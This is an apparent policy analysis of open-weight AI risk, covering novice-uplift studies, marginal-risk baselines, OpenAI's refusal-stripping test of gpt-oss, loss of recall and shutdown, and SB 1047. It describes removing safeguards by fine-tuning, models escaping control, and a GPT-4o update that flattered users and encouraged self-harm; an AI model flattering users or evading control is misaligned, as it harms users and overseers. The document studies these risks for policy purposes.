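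Computer-based studies are cheaper, but they can show only whether a model helps people answer questions or design something on a screen, not whether those people could carry it out in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues consider this gap important because models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks gave the novices in their study only modest help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one computer-based study, with two groups of biology novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each.

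### How developers have classified their models

AI companies had to make decisions before any of these results came in. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year with its stricter "ASL-3" protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

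According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. NTIA faced the same kind of uncertainty but would not recommend restrictions without better evidence of danger. Part of the reason for the difference is that adding a filter to a closed model is a much smaller step than forbidding the publication of model weights.

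This step also hardly works for open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable the filters around it. They expected open models to cross dangerous thresholds soon, because closed models were approaching those thresholds and open models were, by their estimate, six to twelve months behind. A developer that can't rule out serious uplift may be able to release a closed model behind good filters, but has no equally reliable option for an open one.

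### OpenAI's worst-case test

When OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, testing the model as released would have been misleading, because attackers could train it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

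Removing the refusals was easy, and the modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In biology it scored one percentage point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical know-how, and below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below the High threshold. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a recent open model from DeepSeek. In hacking it was weaker than o3.

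OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers then concluded that even this version did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also checked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

This is the most thorough application of the marginal-risk test to a real release among the cases considered here, but its baselines may have biased the results. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with o3 may instead underestimate what gpt-oss would add. They used a version of o3 that never refuses, as an upper bound on what attackers could get by tricking the real one.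 If o3's safeguards work reasonably well, attackers get less than that from o3, and an open model of similar ability adds more.

An open model can also add little to what existing models offer and still be very capable in absolute terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that, on the test of practical know-how, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

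Few developers do anything comparable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing similar tests. It also objects that OpenAI's approach relied on a shifting baseline and internal standards, with no outside oversight. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with baselines. It also warns that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm a model may do later, since people can keep fine-tuning it.

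### Many small steps

Transformer's complaint about a moving target is part of a more general objection that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the current yearly chance of an attack. The chance starts at 1.0%, and ten companies in turn publish models that each add 0.2 points. Every release passes, and the chance triples to 3.0%. If the regulator had measured each release against the original 1.0%, the second would have failed because the total increase would have reached 0.4 points.

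The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a model either with the world before modern AI, for example with the technology of 2023, or with the riskiest models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. If every developer uses the most recent models, each release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

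NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. It also wrote that the risks of open and closed models both need managing. The warning is hard to reconcile with NTIA's own condition that a risk must exceed what existing open models already pose, since an equally unsafe model would add nothing on that measure. NTIA most likely meant the condition as a guide to when restrictions would be useful, not as a test of whether a model is safe.

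Some companies use the most recent baseline themselves. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that thirteen AI developers had published as of October 2025. At least six indicated that they considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

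Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why, arguing that strict safeguards on their own models do little to reduce the total risk if a rival's unprotected model is already available. As conditions, OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce any change publicly, and Anthropic promised to press for government action to reduce the total risk.

This is a reasonable reply for a single company facing a single decision, provided the facts are right. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish those facts. Developers struggle to measure their own models, and they know less about a rival's abilities and safeguards. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models, so a second such model makes things worse even if it is no more capable than the first. Attackers may also be able to combine two models with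 different strengths. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral version of this point, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but probably not for putting everyone's lives at risk. It also criticizes the reasoning as uncooperative, because developers ought to be coordinating to avoid building unacceptable systems at all.

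A company can't undo its rivals' releases, so it has good reason to take them as given when it assesses the marginal risk of its own. A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, so it should ask how much risk all of their releases would add together. But it can't bind developers abroad, as NTIA pointed out, and by December 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese. An American ban would have done little to reduce what attackers could already do with open models, though it might have helped bring about an international agreement.

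A fixed ceiling on total risk would deal with the accumulation problem and still leave room for the marginal test. NTIA sketched something similar in an appendix, using a grid to decide when the government should respond to AI help with weapons. One axis is the expertise a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get. If only someone with a doctorate could succeed, and only with heavily regulated supplies, the suggested response is to do nothing. If an average person could succeed, the government should consider restricting models even when the supplies are heavily regulated. The response would be the same however many small releases it had taken to reach that level of risk. NTIA offered the grid only as a template and left the actual thresholds to agencies with expertise in each kind of weapon.

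## Release that cannot be recalled

A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some of NTIA's commenters saw this as a reason for caution even with models that looked harmless, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release.

### Three powers a developer gives up

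A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model, patch it or see how people use it.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but as NTIA pointed out, anyone who already has a copy can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Very large models may be a little easier to withdraw, since people are more likely to run them in commercial data centres, which can receive legal takedown requests.

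The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. A hospital would probably update its copy, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw would keep the old one, so being unable to force an update matters more for misuse than for accidents. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

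The developer also needs the third power, seeing how people use the model, to know when to use the other two. Without it, they may never learn that anything is wrong.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes these powers as permanently lost after release. It also counts part of the loss as a benefit, because users get a dependable model that the provider can't change or discontinue. Legislators worried about the loss too. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models it covered, and the EU's legislators wrote in a recital to the AI Act that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release.

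### The value of being able to change one's mind

Someone can worry that a release cannot be recalled and still accept that the model gives attackers no extra help today. In the CNAS submission, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought AI models were still poor at sophisticated hacking partly because the most relevant training data was not public. In his example, a government with its own collection of that data could fine-tune a downloaded model and give it abilities that its developer had never seen.

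So the argument is about option value, the economic term for the value of being able to change one's mind. It holds only if people might later learn something bad about the model and the developer would act on it.

Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. On the day of its release, a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do. There is a 2% chance that someone later discovers a way to do serious harm with it. From then on, misuse causes 10 units of damage a month, until better defences put an end to it after 20 months. If the developer controls access, it needs one month to notice the problem and cut attackers off. The expected losses are:

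- with public weights: 0.02 × 10 × 20 = 4 units
- with access that the developer can cut off: 0.02 × 10 × 1 = 0.2 units

The power to cut off access is therefore worth 3.8 units, even though the uplift on release day is zero. The company should still publish the weights if that would bring more than 3.8 units of extra benefit, for instance through research or cheaper products. The 3.8 figure depends heavily on the 2%, which nobody knows how to estimate well. And if the company would keep selling access after the discovery because the model earned too much money, the power to cut it off would be worth nothing.

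A test for uplift can lower the 2% estimate, but not to zero, because testers have only the techniques and data available at the time.

### What OpenAI told NTIA

In its comment, OpenAI (2024) traced its thinking about recall back to 2019, when it was unsure whether people would misuse its new language model, GPT-2, for example to write phishing emails. It released the model in stages, starting with a small version, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020, it offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead. The comment quoted OpenAI's explanation from the time that an API seemed safer than an open-source release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications", and that selling access would help pay for its research.

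OpenAI's main evidence was a recent case in which it and Microsoft detected and disrupted several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

The case shows how monitoring use and withdrawing access work together. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they prevent, because OpenAI didn't tell NTIA how much the hackers had gained from the models or whether losing access slowed them for long.

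OpenAI also told NTIA that its own study had found no significant marginal risk from GPT-4 in creating biological threats. This is consistent with its worry about recall, since the company believed both that its current models were not especially dangerous and that it could learn only so much about a model in the laboratory. It did not ask for a ban on open weights, and wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open and closed releases. But it wanted developers to check very expensive models for catastrophic risks before either kind of release, and to test open models in the modified forms that attackers might create.

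OpenAI thought that if a future model posed severe risks, the way to make an open release safer might be to make society more resilient. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to the model and use it to strengthen their defences. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and health authorities could get better at spotting new outbreaks. OpenAI compared this with a custom in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw keep it secret for a while so that others have time to fix it.

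It called for these defences regardless of any one company's decision about release, because it expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually. This is a large concession, because if others will eventually have the same abilities, a company that can withdraw its own model gains only time, and that time is useful only if somebody uses it to build defences.

In August 2025 OpenAI gave up all three powers over gpt-oss-120b. It had first tested a modified version of the model, the kind of test it had recommended to NTIA.

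### Leaks, and hackers who chose a closed model

Meta admitted in its comment that developers can't issue patches for open models as they can for ordinary software. But it argued that closed models create an "illusion of security", because their weights can leak or be stolen. It cited the March 2024 arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta added that if a closed model were stolen, only its developer would know enough about it to limit the damage, and even the developer might not fully understand it. It argued that with an open model, many outsiders would already have looked for weaknesses and worked on fixes.

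A leak is easy to add to the calculation. Say there is a 25% chance that the weights of the closed model have leaked by the time someone discovers the danger, and that a leak does as much harm as publication. The expected loss from the closed model rises to

0.02 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 200) = 1.15 units

and the value of being able to cut off access falls from 3.8 to 2.85 units. Meta's point therefore reduces the value of control, but it would take a near-certain leak to remove it.

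A leak probably does less harm than publication in most cases, because a thief may keep the weights private. But a thief who can break into a leading AI company is likely to be more dangerous than the average downloader. Meta's phrase fits best where the developer never notices the theft and still believes it can withdraw the model.

Meta itself limited access to some models. It gave its first Llama model to researchers before a wider release, and it shared the weights of Audiobox, a model that generates speech and sound, with only a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others.

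Unlike OpenAI, NTIA took the hackers' use of closed models as a sign that adversaries might choose them even when open ones were available. If so, restricting open weights would achieve less than its supporters hoped. But this doesn't answer OpenAI's argument, which was about what would have happened if the better model had been public. By NTIA's own account, American open models were less powerful than closed ones at the time, so the hackers may have preferred a better model despite the risk of being monitored. Open models are now only months behind, so hackers give up much less capability by using one that nobody can monitor.

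### NTIA's policymaking runway

NTIA expected proof of danger to arrive late because it doubted that tests, which can measure a model's capabilities, could predict all the uses people would find for it. Those uses become visible only after the model is released. If they turn out to be harmful, the developer can shut off access to a closed model, but no one can recall weights that have been openly released.

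NTIA's answer was to use the policymaking runway, the delay before open models match closed ones. It wanted the government to keep measuring this delay, encourage audits of the most advanced closed models, and require those audits where it had the authority. NTIA thought restrictions could be most effective only if imposed before a dangerous ability appeared in an open model, because afterwards it might be impossible to remove that ability from circulation entirely.

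How people use closed models is only a partial guide to what they would do with open weights, because they use closed models under supervision and with safeguards. Some open models also have no closed predecessor. A specialised biology model, for example, might be the first of its kind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2025 estimate of how long the runway is, which can be compared with four later estimates.

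| Source | Date | Type of ability | Open models' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025, so it thought the gap was shrinking. Barry's later figure suggests that this trend may not have continued, though AISI and Barry used different tests.

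The figures show no clear growth in the delay, although Withers had sensible reasons to expect it. He argued that training costs would soon exceed a billion dollars, that leading companies were becoming more secretive about their methods, and that good training data was running short. He also noted that Mistral had kept its newest flagship model closed. Meta told NTIA that nobody could estimate the delay in general, but it also wrote that open and closed models were converging.

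NTIA's own inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the final report, longer than any delay in the table.

A short runway also makes it less valuable for any one company to keep control. In the illustrative calculation, if someone else publishes a model with the same danger three months after the danger is discovered, cutting off the first model prevents only two months of harm. The power to do so is then worth 0.02 × 10 × 2 = 0.4 units instead of 3.8. With a six-month delay, it would be worth 1 unit. If the danger comes from a defect found in only one model, the value remains 3.8 units.

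Companies and defenders can sometimes act before open-weight models catch up, without waiting for a government. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with similarly strong abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution worked, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

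This is close to what OpenAI had proposed in 2024, and it probably did some good. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. So defenders who had found and fixed a flaw during the five months could still be exposed if their updates were slow.

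### Safeguards that survive release

A developer that can't correct a model after release can try to build protection into the weights beforehand. Researchers have made some progress with this, mostly by controlling what a model learns in the first place.

Knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats and made them slower to acquire dangerous abilities through later training. In one experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as toxic language, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It may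 be especially hard to use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also can't stop a model from using information it receives after training.

Other researchers have tried to make trained models resist modification, with less success. Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand extensive further training, but other teams have usually broken them with much less. The methods that withstand more training tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to increase the resources attackers need. It is not yet clear whether anyone can increase them enough to matter.

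Companies often release models with weaker safeguards than the research would allow. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, the safeguards were barely an obstacle. AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Some techniques partly substitute for seeing how people use a model. Researchers can put a hidden watermark in the weights, or compare two models to work out whether one descends from the other. These techniques can help them trace where a model has spread and how people have changed it, but they don't let the developer see or refuse individual requests.

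Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, lets the developer keep its powers for a while. The last step is still irreversible, so the benefit comes from finding problems before that step. If a trial period reduced the chance of a late discovery from 2% to 1% in the calculation above, the expected loss from publishing would fall from 4 units to 2.

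## Shutdown and modified copies in SB 1047

The first version of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required companies to be able to shut down every copy of certain very large models. Read literally, this duty was impossible for any developer of a powerful open-weight model to meet, because a company can't shut down copies that other people have already downloaded. In June, an Assembly committee limited the duty to copies the developer controls. But the bill also expected developers to guard against catastrophes involving copies outside their control, and it still did when Governor Newsom vetoed it.

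### How the text changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is the original bill, and its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version legislators sent to Newsom. Most of the important changes between them came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which considered the bill on 18 June, and from amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August.

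| | February | June, after the committee's changes | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | No threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
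| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls | Copies the developer controls |
| Harm that rules out release | Harm an individual could cause with the model | Harm the model could cause or enable | Harm the model would cause or materially enable |

The $100 million condition kept small companies out of the bill, but it also made the boundary depend on the price of computing. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* pointed out that this price falls quickly. A company could train a model above the threshold and come under regulation, while a competitor that trained one six months later might pay less and escape it. That difference is hard to justify under any of the threat models, because a lower training cost does not make a model safer.

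### Responsibility for modified copies

The bill called any copy of a covered model, modified or not, a derivative. Under the February text, a copy remained a derivative however much someone modified it, and the original developer had to take precautions against its misuse. The 5 June text ended this responsibility once someone fine-tuned the copy with more than 25% of the original training compute. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August Wiener added the $10 million condition. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded both limits became the developer of a new covered model, with their own duties.

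Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model. A start-up spends $2 million fine-tuning it for medical use and has no duties under the bill, so the publisher is still the only one responsible for precautions. A larger company then spends $50 million fine-tuning its own version, using 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the bill, that company is a developer and has to test its version and write a safety plan for it.

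The Assembly committee wasn't sure that a publisher could meet this responsibility. The threshold would make a publisher responsible for its model even after someone else had added nearly a third as much training as the original, although far less can start to change how a model behaves. The committee kept the threshold and arranged for a state agency to revise it from 2027.

Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented the $10 million condition as protection for open source in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The condition protected people who fine-tune models much more than the company that publishes the weights, because a person who modified a dangerous model for less than that amount had no duties under the bill.

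The final wording also had a gap that looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone had stripped of its refusals for a few hundred dollars could fall outside the definition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August version, defines a derivative as a copy or modified version, and the bill required courts to interpret its provisions liberally. A developer would have been unwise to rely on the gap anyway, since a court could still find that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

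### What counted as critical harm

The developer's main duties were about preventing "critical harm". In the final text, this meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
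- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence
- other harms of comparable severity

The item about limited oversight changed a good deal over the summer. In February it covered only financial damage from a model that "autonomously" broke the criminal law. The committee added mass casualties but restricted the item to serious or violent felonies. The final text dropped that restriction and replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the item also covered loosely supervised systems.

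This wording fits both a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it and an AI agent that a criminal tells to rob banks and leaves to work alone. The clause therefore covered more than loss of human control.

The bill also had its own version of the marginal-risk test, and the committee found a flaw in it. Until June, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. This comparison makes sense when an attacker is choosing between tools, but there may be no attacker in the robot's case.

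The committee therefore narrowed the exclusion to harm caused by information that people could get elsewhere. By August, the exclusion applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information without using a covered model. In Calvin's example, it would not protect a model that synthesised obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon, even if each paper was public.

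This baseline also deals with part of the problem of many small steps. A developer could not excuse its model's dangerous instructions on the grounds that a rival's covered model would supply them too. However, the final text also excluded harms that the developer's conduct had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the malicious person could have caused the harm anyway, and a rival's open-weight model might well be relevant to that. The bill would probably have left California's courts to decide how much existing open models should count.

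### From assurance to reasonable care

Under the February version of the bill, a developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, even after experts had modified it. The developer had to consider this before training, when there was no model to test. A later version renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance", which the text defined only as less than full or practical certainty.

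The California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that this put developers in a catch-22, because they had to train a model to find out whether they were allowed to train it. That overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. But the Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks.

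Wiener's August amendments changed the standard to reasonable care, the usual one in negligence law. Courts would consider how good a developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with plans for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The state could collect civil penalties for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million in compute. A court could also award damages.

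*Regulating the Future* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, interprets the duty as one of care against "foreseeable" downstream misuse. This standard is still demanding for open weights. It is widely known in the field that people remove safeguards from downloaded models, so a developer who had tested only the unmodified version would have had a weak defence. The bill required a developer's safety plan to explain how its tests dealt with such modifications. OpenAI later did something similar voluntarily when, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, it trained the model the way an attacker might.

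### Full shutdown

The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Since "a person" could be anyone, this seemed to include a copy on a stranger's computer. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open-source models worried that only developers of closed models could comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz maintained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill was never meant to cover copies held by other people.

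The amendments of 5 June replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a standard licence that was not individually negotiated, which is how most open models are distributed. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was needlessly hard to interpret.

Two weeks later the Assembly committee simplified the definition. A developer would have to be able to stop a covered model's training, the model itself, and any derivatives under the developer's control. The committee explained that developers could build this ability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so the model itself didn't need a switch. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The phrase about control still applied only to derivatives, but the final text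 applied it to the covered model as well.

A shutdown is most useful against a model that is out of control, and the amended duty still covered some of those cases. If a model began to misbehave during training or on its developer's servers, the developer would have needed to be able to stop it. But once the weights were public, the duty would not have covered the copies that were hardest to stop. The amendment removed no working safeguard, because no developer could have stopped those copies anyway.

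As a limited backup, the bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the machines were only running one. This could have stopped a very large operation based on downloaded weights, but few others. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so a customer running a model trained on 13 trillion tokens would have to process about 39 trillion before using as much compute as the original training did.

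The August amendments also weakened the bill's shutdown provisions by removing courts' express authority to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. Under the final text, courts could still issue injunctions and grant any other relief they considered appropriate.

### What the bill still asked of open-weight developers

For copies in other people's hands, the final text treated the developer's duties as follows.

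| Duty | Did it cover downloaded copies? |
|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Protect copies against theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Generally no |
| Test whether modified copies pose an unreasonable risk | Yes, with tests planned before training |
| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards | Yes, before release |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | Yes, before release, as far as reasonably possible |
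| Refrain from release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |

The bill's protections for a downloaded copy therefore depended almost entirely on what the developer had done before publishing the weights. The limit on incident reports is especially relevant to loss of control, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If this happened with a hospital's downloaded copy, neither the hospital nor, in most cases, the developer would have had to tell the state.

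In practice, these remaining duties were probably mainly about misuse. The bill's opening findings refer to AI enabling people to create weapons of mass destruction. To explain how far a developer's liability would extend, Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. Gibson Dunn also described the duty of care in terms of misuse.

The legal text was broader than these examples. The February text prohibited training if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The matching rule on release mentioned only an individual. In June the committee deleted the line about the model itself but rewrote the rule on release to cover any unreasonable risk that a model could cause or enable critical harm. A developer could therefore break the rule by releasing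 a model likely to cause critical harm by itself.

The committee said it made this change mainly because the word "refrain" in the earlier rule was vague, so it may not have intended to widen the threat model. But the rule on release began to cover models escaping human control, the danger for which shutdown would have been most useful, just as the shutdown requirement stopped applying to downloaded copies. A developer that thought its model might escape could no longer rely on switching it off later, and might have had to keep the weights private.

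### The opponents' concerns

Many opponents thought it unfair to make developers responsible for what other people do. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or share open models, compared a model to a word processor in an August letter to Wiener. Nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that a kidnapper won't use it to write a ransom note. They also found "reasonable assurance" too open-ended and doubted that a developer acting in good faith could specify tests that would show every modified copy to be safe, but they did not mention shutdown.

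The comparison works for a model that, like a kidnapper's word processor, gives a criminal little help, but the final bill covered only harms that the developer had caused or materially enabled. A model that guided a novice through making a virus would provide help that the novice probably could not get elsewhere. The organisations' complaint about the "reasonable assurance" standard was stronger, and a week later Wiener changed the standard to reasonable care.

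The R Street coalition made a similar objection to an earlier version of the bill, which included the limited duty exemption. It argued that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, and predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out. "Guarantee" was an exaggeration, since the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. The prediction was more plausible. A developer can't correct a published model, so even a small chance of liability might persuade it to keep the weights private.

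Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, shared this worry, but her main objection was about evidence. In her letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and noted that NTIA had just advised against restricting open weights for now. She also argued that reliable tests for critical harm did not yet exist. Lofgren was therefore judging a bill about future models by present evidence, a difficulty NTIA had also faced.

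Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, also wrote to Newsom on 15 August, according to House Science Committee Democrats. The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading AI companies had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. They added that the bill did not make federal guidance mandatory, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published some guidance in July.

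Other opponents worried about the bill's effect on research. The R Street coalition noted that open models had been essential for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and for safety research in general. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in a comment on an *Open Letter* with 228 signatories that asked Newsom to veto the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, warned that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, as CalChamber (2024) reported, and that a kill switch would discourage students further. These arguments rest on the value of letting outsiders access and scrutinize models. A promise to cover only the most dangerous models would not fully answer them, because those are the very models safety researchers want to study.

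The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected in its letter to Newsom that the bill duplicated federal work, that open-source developers might find compliance impossible, and that small businesses would lose a way to compete with larger ones. It also quoted its own comment to NTIA, which claimed that open weights allow people to find flaws and patch them quickly. However, a patch to a published model helps only the people who install it.

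Several signatories of the open letter wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. One suggested regulating applications such as bioterrorism and fraud, while another compared AI developers to carmakers, whom nobody blames when criminals drive their cars. But bioterrorism is already illegal, and the bill's supporters worried about attackers whom the law would not deter.

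### Kill switches and the "Terminator"

Lofgren also wrote that developers would have to add kill switches, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could turn it off at any time. By then, the bill had for weeks excluded copies outside the developer's control, so this rule would not have affected a start-up that downloaded an open model. Developers of closed models can already cut off start-ups that rent access to them, even without such a law.

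Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer had no duty to be able to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. This was correct, but it did not address Lofgren's other argument, that liability for misuse would stop companies from publishing weights at all. The August amendments came closer to addressing it because, according to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. But few attackers can afford to train a $100 million model, so the protection would seldom have applied to a powerful open-weight release.

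On the question of evidence, Wiener replied that experts and the leading AI companies took these risks seriously, and that waiting for perfectly clear standards would mean never passing a law. He also listed nine other California bills on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, to show that the legislature was also addressing present harms.

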